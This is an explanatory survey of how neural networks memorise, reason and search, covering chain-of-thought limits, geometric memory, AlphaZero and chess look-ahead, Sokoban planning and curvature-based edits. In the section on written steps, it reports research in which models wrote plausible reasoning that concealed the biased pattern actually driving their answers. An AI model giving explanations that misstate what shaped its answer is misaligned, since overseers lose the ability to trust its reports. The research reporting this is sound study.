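Yu and colleagues treat reasoning as a memorisation problem. They ask how many fixed-precision weights a transformer needs to correctly answer every question in a finite set of $N$ questions with one-token answers. For some sets, the number of weights must grow in proportion to $N$, apart from smaller factors such as logarithms, whether or not the model writes intermediate steps.

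If a model always picks the most likely token, its written steps depend only on the question and the weights. When the answers to a set of questions are random, the steps therefore can't contain any information about them that isn't already in the weights.

Yu and colleagues conclude from results like this that chain of thought does not help with every reasoning task. They are right, but the tasks they used have no pattern to exploit. When the answers follow a rule, a procedure can replace most of the table, as in school multiplication, and a model can carry out that procedure in written steps.

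For most of their proofs, Yu and colleagues use a simplified transformer that has no information about token order. Without written steps, it must give the same answer to "aa" and "aaa", because attention averages identical vectors and the average is the same however many there are. This transformer can memorise some data sets only with written steps and others only without them. Position information removes the restriction for models that answer directly, and extra symbols remove it for models that write steps, so for finite data sets these differences come from the simplified design.

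Written steps add run-time memory, since the model can read them back through attention. They might also make stored facts easier to retrieve. A model that can't directly answer a question about somebody's birthplace may still be able to write out a sentence from its training data that contains the birthplace, and then read the answer from it.

### When written steps are not the computation

Written steps are part of the computation only if later forward passes use them. A model that already has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin can write a correct sentence about Texas and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Extra tokens can also help regardless of their content, because the model does more computation at each additional position.

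In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was also inaccurate, but the model produced it after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer.

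Researchers can intervene on the text a model writes, as they do on its activations. After the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", a researcher can change "Texas" to "California" and let the model continue. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the model was using the sentence. An answer of "Austin" is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence or may have detected the mistake.

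Theory implies that a model must use some of the tokens it writes if it reliably solves a task too long for a single pass, as a very long series of swaps may be. Even then, it need not use them as a human reader would.

### Storing facts as positions

Multi-hop questions are hard for an associative memory because it stores each fact as a separate link. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe another way to store linked facts. They treat the facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and each fact is an edge between two nodes. Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score a model gives to node $v$ as the next token after node $u$. In an associative memory, the score is

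$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for node $u$, and the sum covers all edges in the training data. The vectors can be random, since all the information about the facts is in $W$. In what the researchers call geometric memory, there is no separate matrix of links:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi_{\text{geom}}(u) \cdot \Phi_{\text{geom}}(v)$$

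The facts are now stored in the arrangement of the vectors. For example, training might show only the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D from the chain A–B–C–D. An associative memory with vectors at right angles gives A a score of 1 with B and 0 with both C and D, so a program would have to follow the links one by one to discover that D is further from A than C is.

In a geometric memory, the main coordinates of nodes A, B, C and D could be 0.65, 0.27, -0.27 and -0.65. A's score with B is then 0.65 × 0.27 = 0.18, its score with C is -0.18 and its score with D is -0.42. These scores put B, C and D in the right order even though A never appeared with C or D, so a question that spans three links takes only one comparison.

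This kind of recall is only approximate. B and C are neighbours, but their score is -0.07, so a rule that counted only positive scores as links would miss their link. A model needs more coordinates to recover every link exactly.

The four coordinates spread the nodes out as smoothly as possible while keeping neighbours close together. At every node, if we multiply the coordinate by the number of neighbours and subtract the neighbours' coordinates, we get about 0.59 times the original coordinate. For A this gives 0.65 - 0.27 = 0.38, and for B it gives 2 × 0.27 - 0.65 + 0.27 = 0.16. The coordinates are therefore an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix.

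### The path-star experiment

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this idea on path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. One graph had about 50,000 nodes, forming 10,000 paths of six nodes each, counting the shared centre. The model received the last node of a path and had to write the whole path, starting from the centre.

Only the first step away from the centre is hard, because the model must pick the right one of 10,000 neighbours. After that, each node has a single successor. With an associative memory, the model can find that first node only by following the links back from the end of the path.

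The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on every edge in both directions, and on whole paths for 75% of the end nodes. They tested the models on the remaining paths, whose edges had appeared in training only one at a time. On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, the models picked the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for guessing among 10,000 paths. They could do this even when the path training covered only the first node. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, also succeeded.

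Transformers fail at the same task when the graph is in the prompt. On graphs with at most 20 paths, their accuracy at finding whole paths stayed at chance. A graph in the prompt is new each time, so its nodes cannot be arranged beforehand through training.

It is hard to explain how a model succeeds with a graph stored in its weights if it works by following links. The model would have to learn a chain of several lookups from examples that show only the final result. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, and an almost correct chain scores no better than any other wrong one, so gradient descent has little to guide it. When the researchers froze the vectors, which kept them from forming a geometric arrangement, the models failed to learn such chains.

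With trainable vectors, the last and first nodes of a path ended up closer to each other than to nodes on other paths. The model can therefore find the first node by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the last node's vector, because the multi-step work was done during training. A table covering every pair of the 50,000 nodes would need about 1.25 billion entries, whereas one vector of 384 numbers per node takes about 19 million numbers in total. Like the table of quarter-squares, the vectors are a compromise between storing every answer and working each one out.

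### Why a model would store facts this way

Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider several explanations for the geometry and reject them all. A similar arrangement appears when a model trains only on single edges, so practice on whole paths can't be the cause. After brief further training on the first step, such a model is also highly accurate on unseen paths.

A lack of room for an associative memory doesn't explain it either. A layer about 400 wide could hold roughly 400 × 400 = 160,000 associations, enough for these graphs. In smaller experiments, the same models could learn all the edges associatively when the researchers froze the vectors.

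Gradient descent finds the associative solution much more easily than the geometry. In wide models on tiny graphs, the associative solution took two training steps, while the geometry took a hundred or more. The geometry is not much simpler either, since for some graphs an associative memory takes at most twice as many bits.

The researchers have a partial explanation, based on a simpler model. It has nothing between its input and output vectors, so it has no ordinary way to store links associatively. When trained on single edges, it gradually loses all but the smoothest coordinates, even if it has more dimensions than it needs. Those coordinates contain information about distant nodes, as in the A–B–C–D example. But a transformer can store links either way, and the simpler model doesn't explain why it would use geometric storage rather than associative storage. Transformers' arrangements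 are less orderly than the simpler model's, so the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two.

The evidence comes from symbolic graphs and from small and medium-sized models with no general training on text. On a harder graph that branches at every node, the models did better than chance, but the task was much harder when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths. The models also needed training on edges in both directions for the large path-star graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to natural language, where names can take several tokens and facts can be worded in many ways.

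If language models store some facts geometrically, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might reach Austin because the two cities have similar vectors, without looking up Texas. That similarity could also lead a model to infer links that don't exist between things that merely have a lot in common. Facts would also be harder to edit, since moving one vector to correct a fact changes its relation to every other vector. In a purely geometric memory, nobody could remove the multi-step inferences and keep the facts, because both depend on the same vectors.

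## Search inside and outside the network

The phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas" tells the reader to look up the state first and then its capital. Many problems give no such order. A chess position has about thirty legal moves, and nothing on the board shows which one is good. One way to find a good move is search, which means generating candidates, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the results.

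To show that a system searches, a researcher needs to find at least two candidate answers, find the system's evaluations of them, and show that changing an evaluation changes the choice. A good answer alone is not evidence of search, because a chess player who knows an opening by heart can reply correctly without considering alternatives. Representing future steps isn't enough either, since a pianist halfway through a memorised piece also knows the next bars.

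### Search run by an outside program

If each position allows 35 moves, three half-moves (a move, a reply and another move) give 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 lines of play, and six give about 1.8 billion. A traditional chess program evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines and works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the best reply. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 0.9 or 0.2 to the player, depending on the reply, and move B leads to 0.6 or 0.5. The averages are equal, but the program plays B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves the player only 0.2.

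AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, follows far fewer lines. Its network takes a position and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, the expected result on a scale from -1 (loss) to +1 (win). An ordinary program called Monte Carlo tree search calls the network again and again:

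1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it takes the move with the highest score (given below).
2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and stores the probabilities and the value.
3. It adds that value to the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. After a set number of these simulations, it plays a move according to how often it tried each one.

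In its usual form, the score is

$$Q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average value so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$ and 16 simulations done, the scores might look like this:

| Move | Probability from the network | Times tried | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
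| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but B has done better in the lines examined so far, so the next simulation tries B. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the probabilities limit the breadth of the tree and the values limit its depth, because the program can stop at a position and use the network's estimate instead of playing the game out.

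AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest traditional program of the time. AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72.

All three parts of search are easy to find here because programmers wrote the procedure that combines them. The search can also be separated from the network. Anyone can run more simulations without changing a weight, and Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each.

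### Putting the results of search into the weights

AlphaZero's training gradually transfers what the search finds into the network. The program plays games against itself and then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the final result of the game and $\pi_a$ is the share of the simulations that went to move $a$. If the search in the example above ends up spending most of its simulations on B, training raises the probability of B. The next search starts from that better guess.

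In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates of Stockfish, a chess program that uses search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one machine about 24 years to compute.

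The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in its training data. It can't have stored the estimates as a table. Each estimate falls into one of 128 bins and so carries up to 7 bits, which makes up to 107 billion bits for all of them. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could hold about 1 billion bits.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

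| Player | How it picks a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | most probable move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | best value one half-move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | most probable move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | best value one half-move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
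| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | best predicted value of a move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network learned a lot from Stockfish but remained 412 Elo points weaker. Tree search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's rating, which gives it an expected score of 96% against the same network playing without search.

The network of Ruoss and colleagues searches one half-move deep by the definition above, because a program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. It is usually described as playing without search, which is true of longer lines. When checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, the network may switch between the two plans without completing either. If its five best moves all had predicted values above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the researchers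 used Stockfish to choose among them. The often-quoted rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans was therefore achieved with a little outside search. Against other programs online, the rating was 2299.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and let them play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much compute at run time to play equally well. A player that needed a tree of 512 positions could manage with about 34 after ten times the training, and with two or three after a hundred times.

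That trade saves compute overall only if the network will play enough. Ten times the training adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the run-time compute, so it lowers the total if run-time compute would otherwise exceed about 9.6 times the original training compute. Jones was surprised that the exchange rate was so close to even. His explanation is that a search at run time only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position that might come up. The rate comes from one small game, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength also grows predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which makes some trade between training and run-time search plausible there too.

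### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network that imitates a search program might learn to search internally, or it might learn a very large set of rules of thumb. Leela's network is a good test case because it learns its move probabilities from the simulation counts of a tree search, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and its sequence has one position for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The network receives only the starting position,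 but the knight move makes sense only if something in the network takes the rook move into account.

To find out where that happens, the researchers made a small change to each board that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the target square of the third half-move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, which would take a probability from 50% to 13%. The average effect was only 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square that differed between the boards.

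One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the square of the third half-move to the square of the first. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million that the network computes per position, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Blocking the ones that show what the piece could do after the third half-move had an effect of at least 1.5 on the log odds in 60% of puzzles with a longer solution. A probe could read the target square of the third half-move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

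This is strong evidence that a future move affects the network's choice of the present one. Jenner and colleagues call it only look-ahead, because they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines. They found one candidate line and something like an evaluation of it. Oddly, the squares of the opponent's reply mattered much less, although a chess program has to take the reply into account. The researchers suggest that the reply may have been obvious in these puzzles.

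Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Effects of the fifth were clear in some kinds of puzzle and nearly absent in others. Effects of the seventh were small, and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network, so the seventh half-move is probably about as far as the network looks ahead.

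Cruz also looked for positions with two rival lines. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met the conditions, which included a probability of at least 30% for each line's first move. Disturbing the third half-move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This looks like the network evaluating candidate lines and choosing between them, but the move probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one automatically raises the others. The network may evaluate each line separately and compare them only in the last step, the softmax.

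Later work fits that reading. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split both the attention and the feed-forward layers of a newer Leela network into simpler features and found largely separate, parallel pathways for different candidate moves. They describe a position in which White can give checkmate in one move with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that give too much weight to a defensive pawn. A program that tried every legal move would have found the checkmate after one half-move, so the network doesn't reliably use the rules of the game to check what a move does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned priors override look-ahead in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and Cruz accepts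 that sophisticated pattern matching could explain his own results.

### A network that plans a route

The most complete case of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned to play from rewards alone, without any planning program. The network is recurrent, and its three layers run three times before every move and carry their state over to the next move.

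The network's state contains 96 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. The researchers found that 59 of them hold plans. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" grid means that a box on that square will later move right. Erasing what these 59 grids carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. By changing the numbers for box and agent movements, the researchers made the network take a different move of their choice in 88% of cases.

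The planning algorithm can be read from the weights:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. At each step, other weights extend these pieces by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that another route can develop.
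4. If a box has two possible routes, the grids for different directions suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

When the researchers removed the connections that produce this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

All three parts of search are present. The partial paths are the candidates, the positive and negative numbers are their evaluations, and suppression selects among them. The evaluation is crude because the numbers don't record the length of a path, even though each step slightly reduced the player's reward in training. The network tends to take the shorter of two routes because it connects first, and the researchers could make the network take the longer one.

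Knowledge and search are hard to separate in this network because the weights that extend a path also encode how boxes move. The search can still reach a little further. Guez and colleagues, who designed the architecture in 2019, found that giving the network extra time before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

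### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, so they might look for a rhyme only when they reach the end of a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". Across a sample of 25 poems, such replacements determined the last word about 70% of the time.

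The model therefore has at least two candidate words available, and the one it chooses shapes the words before it. The experiment doesn't show how the model evaluates the candidates. Both might come directly from memory, prompted by the sound of "grab it" and, for "rabbit", by the carrot. The model also still used "green", which doesn't rhyme, so any check for rhyme either happens earlier or is too weak to override a strong intervention.

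An older result gives even less evidence of search. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two language models with 7 billion weights to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks. Probes could decode the next few steps of a successful plan from the activations, with lower accuracy for later steps. The models evidently represent part of a future plan, but the probe results don't indicate that they evaluated any other plan.

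### Learning to search a graph

If training can produce internal search, larger models might learn to do it better. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small transformers on graphs. Each prompt listed a new graph's links, a starting node and a goal, and the model had to give the next node on a path to the goal.

With carefully balanced training data, the models learned to do this. They built up the set of nodes reachable from each node, working on all nodes at once. If each set covers everything within two links, combining it with the sets of its members covers four links, and the next layer can cover eight. The reach doubles with each layer, much as combining swaps in pairs halves the number of rearrangements. The model can then pick a neighbour whose set contains the goal, which amounts to a search with all three parts.

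On larger graphs, however, the models had more and more trouble learning the task, and adding weights did not help. Letting them write out the search step by step did not solve the problem either. Network depth doesn't explain the failure, since doubling needs few layers. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models of the same kind will not search robustly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models trained from scratch on a single task, but the result shows that an algorithm can fit in a network's layers and still be very hard to learn through training.

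### Search in written reasoning

A reasoning model searches more visibly, by writing down an attempt, checking it and trying something else. To find two whole numbers with a sum of 20 and a product of 91, it might start by writing that 10 × 10 is 100, which is too high. It might then try 9 × 11, which is 99, and 8 × 12, which is 96, before reaching 7 × 13, which is 91. As with the written-out swaps, each line needs only a small calculation, and the text also records which attempts failed.

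Training can encourage this without any examples of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model's responses became much longer and began to include rechecking and changes of approach. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

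Longer reasoning can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57%. But in 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found tasks, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details, on which longer reasoning made models less accurate.

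An outside program can also take many separate answers and choose among them. If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 5%, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues let a model make 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs with at least one correct fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with all 250.

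A correct answer among the attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. Suppose each attempt has a $p$ = 5% chance of being right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Accepted answers are then right only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 51% of the time, and more attempts don't improve that figure. Majority voting has a similar limit because it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Brown and colleagues found that voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though correct solutions kept appearing. The method therefore helps most with programs that have tests and proofs that can be checked mechanically.

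Extra computation on search is more worthwhile when the verifier is better. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025, learned to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. By generating many proofs, grading them and revising the best ones, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In both systems, as in AlphaZero, networks propose candidates and a program manages them.

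Accuracy in such systems often rises by a roughly constant amount each time the run-time compute is multiplied by ten. The formula for a single problem predicts faster improvement, with the failure rate falling exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that the slower overall improvement comes from differences between problems. If some problems need ten attempts, others a hundred and others a thousand, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve one more group. How long the improvement lasts depends on how many problems the model solves very rarely and how many it never solves.

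### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning, the method behind R1-Zero, makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward. It might therefore only favour solutions the model could already find. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models solved more problems.

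A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only A.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept an advantage. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts the original was given.

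The question has no useful answer if a solution counts as "existing" whenever its probability is above zero. A softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible proof would already exist in the original model. By the same standard, AlphaZero would count as able to play brilliantly before training, even though an untrained network that picks among 35 moves at random will produce a particular sequence of 40 good moves only about once in $10^{62}$ attempts.

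In practice, training has to sample a solution at least once before it can reward one. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models on a number puzzle. One already tended to check its work and backtrack, and it improved far more than the other. The second model caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of checking and backtracking, even when those examples reached wrong answers.

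Training can also reach rare solutions in stages. If a problem needs two steps and the model takes each one 1% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, which may be too rare to learn from. On easier problems that need only one of the steps, it gets a reward once in 100 attempts. If practice on them raises each step to 50%, the model solves the harder problem a quarter of the time. Short training on a narrow set of problems offers few such stages, which may partly explain why Yue and colleagues and the Nvidia group got different results.

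## Telling recall from calculation in trained models

Researchers can test whether a language model's memory is separable from its other abilities by removing the text it has memorised and seeing what else stops working. They first need to find the weights that hold that text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to look for them. The loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces, and its curvature describes how fast that error grows when the weights are disturbed.

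### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Moving a trained model's weights a small distance $\delta$ in some direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25 if $h$ is 50, but by 0.005 if $h$ is 1.

Earlier studies found sharp curvature around memorised examples, because reciting a passage word for word requires precise weights and a small change to them causes errors. But a direction in weight space that is sharply curved for one passage can be nearly flat when averaged over many texts. Suppose 1,000 texts each have a curvature of 1 along one direction, and only one of them, a memorised passage, depends on a second direction, with a curvature of 50. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and 0.05 along the other. Memorised text should therefore depend mostly on directions that are flat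 on average.

Computing every curvature is impractical, because the full table (the Hessian) has an entry for each pair of weights. For a matrix of 1,000 × 4,000 weights, that is 16 trillion entries. K-FAC, an approximation that James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, needs only two much smaller matrices. For each token, it takes the activations $a$ that enter the weight matrix and the gradient $g$, which measures how much the loss would change with each of the matrix's outputs. It then averages over all tokens:

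$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Each of these matrices has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures the strength along it. The eigenvalue $\mu_j$ of $A$ is large if inputs are often strong along the direction $v_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $G$ is large if the loss depends heavily on the output along $u_i$. K-FAC estimates the curvature of the weight component $u_i v_j^\top$ as the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which treats the two factors as independent.

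Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and computed $A$ and $G$ for matrices in the feed-forward layers.
2. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$.
3. They ranked the components by $\lambda_i \mu_j$ and kept the highest until these made up 60% of the total curvature.
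4. They set the other $C_{ij}$ to zero and put the matrix back together.

The final edit changed the input matrices of the feed-forward layers in three of the model's 32 blocks, numbers 23 to 25.

### What disappears with the memorised text

To find memorised text, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also collected famous quotations the model could finish. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on each kind of task, with one example of each.

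| Kind of task | Share of score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without it | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |

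The two versions of TriviaQA are useful to compare because only one requires the model to recall the answer from its weights. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

The loss in mathematics can be confined to a single step. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same solution as the original, including both multiplications (80 and 160), until the last line, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, the edited model kept only 40% of the original's score, well below the range in the table.

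The gains in logic mean less than they seem to. Merullo and colleagues give an example of improved reasoning on the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model reaches the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. It groups the terms as "(False or not (True)) and False", which is false whatever the outer brackets contain, and it wrongly evaluates the part in those brackets as true. On some other tasks, the original model had almost no ability to lose. When tracking seven shuffled objects, it scored 15.2% before the edit and 16.8% after it, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

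The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. The researchers trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Memorised or just rarely used

The edit covers three layers in one family of language models. Merullo and colleagues chose those layers by searching for an edit that suppressed recitation while preserving general performance, so other layers may mix these abilities differently. The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

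Curvature may not be essential, either. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data, ranks the components of a matrix by how strongly they can act on an input. After the weakest components were removed from one layer, the model still recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% after the curvature edit. In a smaller OLMo-2 model, however, the curvature edit suppressed more quotations. The model still recited 27.7% of them after that edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

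The arithmetic loss also depends on the method. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It cut recitation of training passages to 6.0% but left the GSM8K score at 61.0%, so a model can stop reciting those passages and keep most of its arithmetic. However, the edited model still completed 60% of the quotations, and it often responded to memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure". BalancedSubnet may disrupt the output on such prompts without removing the memory.

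The arithmetic loss is even harder to interpret, because average curvature depends partly on how often the sample of text uses a direction. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a sum, and every sum uses the same general method of adding, with a curvature of 1 on those tokens. The average curvature is 0.001. A direction with a curvature of 20 that serves only one memorised passage, making up one token in 20,000, has the same average. With K-FAC, a general method would therefore look like a memory if the text rarely needed it. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Repeating the measurement on text full of arithmetic would be a useful check, but it also helps to look directly at how models add.

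### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorised sums. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token and so has no separate digits to work with.

When the model solves 226 - 68, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer, for which about 200 units in each layer (1.5%) are enough. These units work like the key-value memories that Geva and colleagues described, except that their keys are numerical patterns. For example, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes answers in that range. Other units respond to an even first number or to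 results with a particular remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one such pattern.

A model can reach an answer by combining several rules, even if none of them determines it alone. For 36 + 59, one rule might promote the numbers from 90 to 99 and another might promote numbers ending in 5, and 95 is the only number that both promote.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching off all the units that implement one of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the rule covers, and fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several rules support each answer, and some units also fail to respond to problems their rule should cover.

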